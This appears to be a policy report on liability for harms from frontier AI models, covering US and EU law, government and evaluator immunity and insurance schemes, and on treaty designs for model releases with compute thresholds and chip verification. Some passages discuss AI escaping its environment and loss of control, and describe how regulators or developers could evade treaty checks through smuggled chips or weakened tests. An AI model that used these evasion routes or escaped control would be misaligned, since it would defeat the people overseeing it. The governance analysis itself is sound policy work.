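| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle whether AI is a product by defining an AI system as a "covered product". If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to prove that a better one existed. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict.

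The RISE Act would create a narrow safe harbour based on disclosure, not government approval. PYMNTS reports that a developer would have to publish the model's key design specifications and a model card (a summary of what the model does and where it fails). The immunity would cover mistakes made when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses AI to serve a client, so it would be irrelevant to the factories.

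Hawley's newer bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the bill. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if it added to state claims rather than replacing them. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

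Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released the draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their agents (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators also want a duty of care, but Stan reports that their September draft would override state AI laws. In contrast, under a federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

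California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. In its 2025 session, Rhode Island considered but did not pass a bill that would have imposed strict liability for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If the attack on the factories qualified, clearance would not protect the developer, because strict liability applies however careful the developer was. Under the bill, a developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. That would discourage reckless releases and probably many harmless ones.

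### Does the FRONTIER Act leave damages claims intact?

A developer mostly remains liable after its model has been cleared, although the July text never mentions damages claims. Section 9 overrides any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. After *Riegel*, a developer could argue that "requirement" includes the duties behind a damages claim.

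The argument would probably fail, because the same section preserves generally applicable laws, such as negligence and product liability, that do not target AI developers. It would be strongest against a claim that the developer should have warned the public about a catastrophic risk, since such a warning is similar to disclosure. But the victim could answer that any manufacturer has a duty to warn.

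If California could no longer enforce SB 53, victims would struggle to make one of their arguments, that violating the law proves negligence. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a state law that made AI developers strictly liable. The exception for general laws would not protect such a law, because it would target AI developers. But it probably falls outside the ban, because it would not require disclosure, an audit or a report.

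A court can also block a damages claim because it obstructs a federal scheme. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the claim conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually, even though the statute expressly preserved common-law liability. This argument would be weak under the proposed FRONTIER Act, since no official would approve a model and a favourable report from a private evaluator is not a federal decision. It would be stronger under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. Congress could prevent most of these disputes by stating in either bill that compliance does not limit a developer's liability under state law. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation support that principle.

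### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly defines software, including AI, as a product, a question American courts are still debating. The maker of a defective product must compensate victims even if it was careful. If a victim's case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

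Regulatory compliance is closest to the second row of the table. Courts must consider safety rules when they decide whether a product is defective, but meeting those rules does not rule out liability. A company is not liable if the law required the defect, which would rarely be true of an AI model. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument could help a developer whose model had an ability that the best available tests missed, but not the developer in the example, which knew about the flaw and could have fixed it with an update.

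But the factories could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data unless the data is used for work. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes model weights would probably qualify for this exemption, but a company that publishes them to attract paying customers might not.

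Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped businesses as well. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. A European factory would therefore have to sue under national law, and the member states differ on how much of the developer's fault it would have to prove.

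## Can the government or an outside evaluator be made to pay?

Under current law, the government or an outside evaluator can be made to pay only in rare cases. The US government is usually immune if it clears a dangerous model, and a company that loses money because officials blocked a safe one will seldom get compensation. Private evaluators may owe damages under ordinary state law, but the proposed FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators from almost all claims over a catastrophe. The cost would then fall on the developer, if it could pay, and otherwise on the victims.

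### When officials clear a dangerous model

Sovereign immunity stops people from suing the US government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims over a federal employee's negligence if a private person would be liable for the same conduct under state law. But the Act excludes any claim over a "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion.

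The leading case on regulators is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from an oral vaccine, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family sued over the government's decisions to license the vaccine and to release the batch. The Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the exception covered everything a regulator does. It held that the exception applies only if the official had a choice and that choice involved a judgment about public policy.

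Under the vaccine rules, officials had to receive the manufacturer's test data, examine the product and determine that it met safety standards before they licensed it. The exception did not apply if they skipped one of those steps, because they had no discretion to do so. If they followed every step but reached the wrong answer, the exception applied only if they had weighed policy rather than merely applied scientific standards. The Court left a lower court to decide which they had done.

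It contrasted this with *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), in which crash victims sued over aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified without inspecting them. The agency had chosen to make spot checks because it could not inspect everything, and the Court held that this choice was immune.

The table applies these rules to an agency that clears AI models.

| What the agency does | Likely result |
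|---|---|
| Clears a model without running a cyber test that the statute requires | The claim can go ahead |
| Runs the test, records a fail and clears the model although the rules forbid it | The claim can go ahead |
| Misreads a score against a fixed pass mark | The claim can probably go ahead |
| Wrongly decides that a model's benefits outweigh its risks | Immune |
| Tests only some models, as the statute allows, to save money | Immune |

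An agency that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore prefer vague duties, which are also easiest to neglect. But an agency can bind itself through its own policies. The Berkovitz family alleged that officials had adopted a policy of testing every batch, and the Court let that claim proceed too. The White House's unpublished testing framework might contain a similar commitment, but a victim could not rely on it without seeing the document.

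The victim must also prove that the missing test would probably have prevented the harm. That should be possible if the test catches 80% of dangerous models, but not if it catches only 40%, because the model would probably have passed anyway. A weak test therefore helps protect the agency that skipped it. The Act also bars claims based on misrepresentation, which could defeat a claim by a hospital that bought a model because the government had certified it as safe. It does not cover injuries suffered abroad.

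The bill in the US House of Representatives contains few mandatory steps of this kind. The Commerce Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so a decision not to issue one would almost certainly be immune. But the Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a frontier developer. If nobody opened a report about stolen weights, a victim could argue that officials had skipped a required step. The government would reply that an official who had read the report might still have done nothing.

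### When officials block a safe model

A developer that overturns an order in court can put its model on the market but cannot recover the revenue it lost. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow money damages, and the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over discretionary decisions and interference with contracts. The House bill does not provide compensation for emergency orders either.

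The developer could sue under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer whose model is blocked still has the weights, so it would have to show that the restriction went far enough to count as a taking. To decide this, courts consider the size of the loss, what an investor could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action.

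Short delays rarely count as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around a lake was not automatically a taking. Fable 5 was restricted for 18 days. The developer's best argument is that a model loses value much faster than land. If a laboratory releases a model every 60 days, an 18-day block takes up 30% of the time before the next release, and a 45-day provisional order takes up 75%.

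One precedent, *Yancey v. United States* (1990), favours the developer. Turkey farmers won compensation after a bird flu quarantine made their healthy flock unprofitable. But in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the same appeals court refused to compensate a rifle importer after the government revoked its permits, because the company had entered a trade that depended on government permission. Export controls look more like the rifle case. A developer would have a somewhat stronger claim if the government blocked a purely domestic release, though the government would argue that nobody has a right to sell a dangerous product.

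Customers are even less likely to be compensated. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and a company with a valuable contract to buy some of that steel received nothing. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. By that reasoning, a customer like Legion LegalTech could not recover from the government for losing access to Fable 5.

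A customer could instead sue the developer for failing to provide the service, but American contract law generally excuses a company that obeys a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. OpenAI's standard business terms also cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's are comparable, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Under that cap, a firm that paid $3,000 a month could recover at most $36,000, however much business it lost. After the June shutdown, customers who had upgraded since Fable 5's launch could cancel for a partial refund, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*.

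A developer that withdrew a model after an informal request might have a weaker excuse, because it could legally have refused. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 because the request came before general release.

Congress could create a right to compensation for blocks that had no reasonable basis. This would be fair to developers and would make officials think before acting on a phone call. But if the government had to pay for wrongful blocks and remained immune for wrongful clearances, an agency with a small budget would have a financial reason to clear doubtful models. Limiting compensation to a modest amount, such as the developer's costs of contesting the order, would distort decisions less. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in *Commission v. Schneider Electric* (2009), after the Commission had unlawfully blocked a merger. Schneider could recover the cost of taking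 part in a second review, but not its loss from selling the target company at a reduced price.

### To whom does a private evaluator owe a duty?

An evaluator owes its client, the developer, whatever care their contract requires. Its duty to people outside that contract is less certain. The closest comparison is with auditors of company accounts.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on accounts that an auditor had carelessly approved, and lost its money when the borrower collapsed. New York's highest court held that the auditor did not owe the lender a duty of care. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Auditors remained liable to outsiders for fraud. Many states have since extended the duty to a limited group that the auditor knows will rely on its report, such as a bank considering a particular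 loan.

An AI evaluator might therefore be liable to an insurer that received its report, but not to the millions of people who simply use the model. For physical harm, however, many states hold a company liable if it agrees to do safety work for someone else and its carelessness increases the danger to others. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court let people hurt by an exploding extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, the private body that had approved its design. If an attacker used an AI model to wreck a factory's machinery, the factory's owner could make the same argument against an evaluator that had carelessly passed the model's safeguards.

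### What the FRONTIER Act bill would do

The bill would end most such claims by making a licensed IVO immune from any federal or state claim over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The June draft already included a liability shield for IVOs, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention the immunity in its summary of the July bill.

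The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill defines as in a 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and medicines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, and can't demand the IVO's documents until the court has had a chance to dismiss the case. The 2005 law set up a fund for people with serious injuries, but the bill doesn't.

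The exception does not cover property damage. If an IVO lied in its report and an attacker then destroyed $2 billion of factory machinery without hurting anyone, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts but sets no fine for doing so, because its civil penalties for assessments apply only to developers. The Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's licence, and prosecutors might charge it under general laws against lying to the government.

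The immunity covers only losses from an actual catastrophe. An IVO that wrongly called a safe model dangerous could therefore face a claim from the developer for lost sales, unless their contract ruled it out. A careless IVO would then be safer from lawsuits if it approved the model, which is the opposite of what a safety law should encourage. The threat of losing its licence only weakly discourages careless approval. Congress should extend the immunity to good-faith warnings.

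The bill would also treat similar evaluators differently. Outside auditors who check each year whether a developer follows its own safety framework would get no immunity, and the bill does not clearly protect a specialist laboratory that tests biological risks as an IVO's subcontractor.

### Careful evaluators or none at all

Sponsors have a good reason to offer some protection. In an invented example, an IVO earns $10 million a year from a developer and has $20 million in assets. Each year it has a 1% chance of carelessly missing a flaw that leads to $2 billion in damage.

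| Rule | Average yearly cost to the IVO |
|---|---|
| Full liability, with enough insurance to pay | 1% × $2 billion = $20 million |
| Full liability, with no insurance | 1% × $20 million = $200,000 |
| Liability capped at $100 million, with compulsory insurance | 1% × $100 million = $1 million |
| Immunity | Zero |

No one would accept the work if full insurance cost twice the fee. Without insurance, the IVO would risk bankruptcy, but victims would collect only 1% of their losses. Insurance under the capped rule would cost a tenth of the fee, which is enough for an insurer to check the IVO's methods and probably not enough to drive the IVO out of business. Germany already caps what company auditors owe for ordinary negligence.

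Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices, and want it to leave no gap in liability. The bill sets a looser condition, requiring only that an IVO held a licence when it made the assessment. Victims could not sue the government for the IVO's conduct either, because the Tort Claims Act covers federal employees and not a private firm that a developer has hired. They might still sue the government if the Under Secretary had licensed the IVO without first making the bill's required finding that its plan was adequate. That claim would closely resemble the one in *Berkovitz*.

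### Where could the money come from?

A developer may not have enough money or insurance to cover a catastrophe. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for at most 15% of the damage from a $2 billion attack. Specialist AI policies limit cover to $25–50 million per customer. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from ordinary business policies.

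Insurers worry that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some people in the insurance industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report led by an AI insurance company, argues that policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates.

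| Source of money | Who pays | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer has a reason to inspect | Insurers offer too little cover |
| Industry pool | All frontier developers, after a disaster | Larger sums, and rivals have a reason to watch each other | Few companies share the bill |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who lose their money if a defined disaster occurs | Raises money outside the insurance industry | It is hard to define the disaster |
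| Public backstop | Taxpayers | Can cover the largest losses | Developers have less reason to be careful |

Compulsory insurance would make developers' promises to pay more credible, but it might not make developers safer. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced good security. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered "captives", insurance companies they would own. A statute should not accept a captive as sufficient cover, because it would mostly hold the developer's own money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds, which are already used to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. However, investors can verify an earthquake's strength more easily than a model's part in an attack.

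### How the nuclear scheme works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool. Each American nuclear site buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise that to $165.9 million. The most that victims of one accident can collect is therefore:

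$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = about $16.3 billion

The owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. Congress would decide whether to provide money above the limit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. The Act does not guarantee that taxpayers will cover the rest, although CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers.

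In exchange for the limit, reactor owners accept all liability to the public and must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Victims don't have to work out whether the operator or a parts supplier was to blame. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has used the industry pool.

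The scheme has therefore never had to cover a disaster like Fukushima, where damages exceeded $90 billion. The limit on liability for an American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause.

### Should AI copy it?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. CSIS, whose report Fathom funded, wants Congress to prepare a layered insurance scheme but wait for better data on losses before starting it. According to CSIS, the July insurance report suggests about $500 million of private cover per developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

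The best argument for a pool is that it makes each company pay for its rivals' mistakes. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers might do the same, although they would be reluctant to show their models to competitors. Accepting all liability would also help victims who now have to divide the blame among a developer, a customer and a criminal with no money.

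But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If the five companies with CAISI testing agreements shared a $20 billion pool equally, each might owe $4 billion, about 25 times the charge for one reactor. A disaster could also bankrupt the developer responsible and leave the others to pay its share. CSIS adds that regulators know where every reactor is, while companies build the same AI model into thousands of unrelated products. Officials would need a clear definition of an AI catastrophe, or insurers and developers could spend years arguing over whether one had occurred.

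Congress could copy the pool without the limit on liability. Japan requires nuclear operators to hold insurance but does not cap what they owe. Unlimited liability left the operator with more to lose, but it did not spare taxpayers, because the Japanese government still had to intervene financially after Fukushima. For AI, a limit of $16.3 billion would cover less than 2% of the cost of a $1 trillion pandemic and would weaken the developer's reason to prevent one.

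The FRONTIER Act bill does not require insurance. Under a licensing system, the agency could refuse to clear a model until its developer proved it was insured, much as reactor owners must insure their plants. A developer that published weights from another country would pay nothing into an American pool, even if most of the victims were American.

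## How would a treaty on model releases work?

A treaty on model releases would commit countries to hold back dangerous models under similar rules, so that a model blocked in one country is not released in another. No such treaty exists, and the United States opposes global rules. Most proposals combine national regulators with international checks on chips and large training runs. Inspectors could already track large numbers of chips fairly well, but they would need much closer access to confirm what a model can do, and rival governments are unlikely to allow it.

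### The most lenient country decides

Suppose American officials block a model, and a month later a developer in another country releases one just as capable. If that developer offers it only through its own servers, the US government can try to cut off American users, but an attacker abroad can still use it against an American hospital. If the developer publishes the weights, its own government has in effect cleared the model for the whole world.

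The test in the earlier example catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Suppose three countries each run a test this accurate, and the tests' mistakes are independent.

| Rule for publishing weights | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a harmless model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One country's clearance is enough | 1 − 0.8³ = 49% | 0.1³ = 0.1% |
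| A single body decides for everyone | 20% | 10% |
| All three countries must clear it | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27% |

The top row describes the world without a treaty, at least for a developer that can choose where to publish. The rule in the bottom row is much safer, but it would block more than a quarter of harmless models, and any of the three governments could use its veto to hold back a competitor. In practice, the three countries would probably use similar tests and miss the same things, which would bring the top and bottom rows closer to the middle one.

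### Common rules, applied by each country

The least ambitious design leaves every decision with national regulators but makes them apply the same minimum rules. The campaign group ControlAI offers a template in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10^25 operations. Data centres would need a separate licence if they can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Companies building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

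The data centre threshold is very low. A centre just above it, running at full speed, would take more than three years (10^8 seconds) to perform 10^25 operations. A threshold this low makes sense only as a way to stop a developer from splitting one large training run across many small sites.

The regulator could also enforce four prohibitions on models of any size. They cover systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems without a robust safety argument, systems that can escape their environment, and AI that improves other AI. A developer that broke them could lose its licences, have its model deleted and be prosecuted. The prohibition on AI improving AI would be very hard to apply in late 2026, because the leading laboratories already use AI to write most of their code.

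*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also starts with national regulators, but adds two international layers. Domestic rules would tighten in stages. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier training run before starting it, and might eventually need approval. They would have to protect the model's weights from theft, and the largest data centres would report how customers use their chips. Finally, after independent tests, regulators could authorise a release, refuse it, or ask for more tests or safeguards first.

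Belfield proposes placing an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), above the national regulators. It would check that each country's regulation met common standards, promote research and share the benefits of AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would penalise countries without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing the most advanced chips.

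Chips give this plan leverage over most of the world. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the leverage is weaker over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States and its allies control the supply, so it is unclear who would withhold chips from an American government that broke the rules. China is building its own chips, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders" from China for the chips it may still buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, access to American chips is still valuable to China, though less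 so each year.

National enforcement can also fail because a regulator agrees to a rule and then stops applying it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines Chinese regulators giving way to laboratories and local officials, with some underreporting on one training run and a deliberately weakened test on another, until the treaty's limits have little effect. The post treats this as a danger mainly in one-party states, but the concern that the White House could alter or hide CAISI's findings suggests that the United States faces it too.

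### Recognising another country's clearance

Under mutual recognition, a developer would go through one review, and other countries would accept the result. In aviation, for example, the Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges countries to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness, as long as the issuing country applies standards at least as strict as the international minimum. The United States and the EU go further in a separate agreement, under which each regulator relies on much of the other's work when it approves a new aircraft design.

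The system depends on trust in the regulator that did the original review. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the EU did so a day later. The US regulator, which had certified the aircraft, followed on 13 March. European officials then examined the aircraft themselves and let it fly again about two months after the US did. A treaty on AI would need to give its members the same right to stop recognising a clearance at short notice.

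That right is much less useful for AI. A country can bar an aircraft it distrusts from its airspace, but it can't keep out model weights that anyone can download. Aircraft regulators also share detailed standards based on decades of accidents, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Aircraft makers need approval for significant design changes, while AI developers alter their models every few weeks.

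Countries could instead recognise each other's test results but still decide for themselves whether to approve a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that this may be unavoidable for the most sensitive tests, because a government institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The British and American institutes have already tested models together, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but the United States might not accept a Chinese test of a Chinese model.

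Another proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would certify countries rather than models. An international organisation would check whether each country met common standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This gives companies a commercial reason to lobby their governments to join, which is probably the proposal's best feature.

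### An international body that can refuse

The third design gives the decision to an authority above the national regulator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes two compute thresholds. Countries would ban training above the upper one. Between the two, a developer would have to report its code, its data and the number of operations it expected to use, and could start training only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved. A technical body would then monitor the run and could ask for data on the model at set points.

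The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. Members of an Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft restricts some AI research, because better algorithms gradually "lower the bar to train a potentially lethal AI".

This design handles the problem of the lenient country better than the others, since a developer would need both rivals to agree. It also seems the least likely to be accepted by either government. Because its main control comes before training, it suits people who think building the model is itself dangerous. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, since it would stop a lot of harmless work and might still miss a small distilled model.

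Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Government testers would examine each model above the threshold during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause development. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike several rival drafts, it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

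It leaves open what happens when the institutes disagree, which seems likely if an American institute says a Chinese model is too dangerous. It also leaves open where the institutes would get their authority. Neither the British nor the American institute can order a developer to stop, and China has no single national institute, though researchers have identified five bodies that share the role. Each country would have to pass a law before its institute could do what the treaty required.

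| Proposal | Trigger | Main obligations | Who decides | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | 10^25 operations for training; 10^17 per second for data centres | Three licences, four prohibitions | A board in each national regulator | Chip tracking and customer checks | Loss of licence, deletion of the model, prosecution |
| Belfield's plan | 10^26 operations at first | Risk assessment, security, tests before release | National regulators, whose systems an agency certifies | Usage reports, data centre audits, a chip registry | No imports of advanced chips; sanctions on developers |
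| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | A compute threshold that safety institutes set | Audits of models, security and management | The network of institutes | Chip sales records, remote monitoring, inspections | A pause, which each country must enforce itself |
| MIRI's agreement | A monitored and a prohibited level of compute | Report large runs; no training above the upper level | Inspectors from both countries, subject to vetoes | Supervised access and checks during training | Inspectors refuse the run |

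Only Belfield's plan would penalize countries as well as developers. That matters because a review of international treaties, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, found that treaties have worked best when they dealt with trade or finance and included a way to enforce them.

### Could the thresholds change without a new treaty?

Any number in a treaty on AI will soon be out of date. Proposed compute thresholds start as low as 10^21 operations, and one draft would have governments meet at least once a year to review them. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests leaving such numbers out of the main text, just as the NPT leaves out the details of nuclear inspections.

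The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has the best-tested procedure for updating a treaty's limits. Governments can adjust the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

An adjustment goes through these steps:

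1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before a meeting.
2. The members try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The change takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, even for countries that voted against it.

The original treaty required a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Governments used adjustments to turn that into a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries.

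In an AI treaty, moving a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 could be an adjustment. Adding a new kind of trigger, such as the compute a model uses when it runs, would probably need an amendment. The procedure would also have to be faster, because a year passes between proposal and effect, and at recent rates the training compute of frontier models quadruples in that time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who research compute thresholds, have suggested reviews as often as every couple of months.

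Voting is a more serious problem. The ozone treaty's members could outvote any one country, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let others set limits on its AI industry. If both had a veto, either could block any change. The treaty could instead lower its threshold on a fixed schedule, say by half each year, unless members voted to stop it. The rate would be a guess, but deadlock would make the rules stricter rather than weaker.

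The ozone negotiators also had an advantage that AI negotiators lack. They knew which chemicals damaged the ozone layer and could measure the damage, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Frontier models have no substitute that does the same work without the same abilities.

### Would either side keep its promise?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing while the other holds back.

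Suppose a government assigns 3 points to both countries holding back, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. Racing while its rival held back might be worth 4 if it brought a lasting advantage. In that case, the government would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and its promise to hold back would be worthless without a heavy penalty for breaking it.

But a model that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, the speaker calls this a basic difference from nuclear weapons, which do give their owner an advantage. If that danger cuts the value of racing alone to 2, the calculation changes. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps its promise. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back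 is better when:

3*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/2

Each government would hold back if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same, and inspections could provide that confidence. They could not help much in the first case, where a government does better by racing even if it knows its rival will keep its word. An analysis in War on the Rocks says of its own inspection scheme that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists."

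Agreement therefore depends mainly on a factual belief about AI that the two governments may not share. The case for restraint is also stronger for loss of control than for cyberattacks, because a government might reasonably think it could keep a powerful hacking model to itself and gain an advantage.

### What inspectors could check

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that inspectors can verify and independent auditors can examine. This is much more plausible for controls on chips than for tests of models.

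| What the treaty limits | What outsiders could check now | What they could not yet check reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales, customs records, large data centres | Small or smuggled clusters |
| Training runs | Power use, cloud companies' usage reports | What a particular chip was computing |
| Tests | That the developer ran an agreed test, if inspectors attend | That the model lacks an ability it did not show |
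| Releases | Public launches and published weights | Use inside the company or by an army |

How hard it is to count chips depends on the threshold. Take a chip with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, running at 30% of that speed. The number a developer would need for a 90-day training run is:

threshold / (2.25 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 90 × 86,400)

For 10^26 operations, that is about 19,000 chips, and for 10^24 it is about 190, which would fit in a few racks. If a registry covered 10 million chips, a cheater would have to hide 0.19% of them to reach the higher threshold but only 0.002% to reach the lower one. Satellites and electricity records help detect the biggest sites. Belfield estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, possible by 2030, would need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. A site running 10^24 operations would not stand out from an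 ordinary office building's computer room.

A low threshold formally covers more of the dangerous models but makes the treaty much easier to break. Enforcing one requires tracking chips almost one by one.

Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most ready of the methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, mechanisms inside the chips. Engineers could give each chip an identifier and a way to report its location, but that needs more research, and governments would have to modify or retire the chips already in use. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so the method protects the owner's secrets but can't distinguish training from other work.

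### What nuclear inspections can teach

The IAEA is the usual model for AI inspections. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let inspectors count it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size in time to respond. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. Countries can choose whether to accept it.

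Chips resemble plutonium in that they are physical, expensive and hard to make. But a chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model within hours, and examining the chip does not show what it was used for. A finished model is even less like plutonium, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

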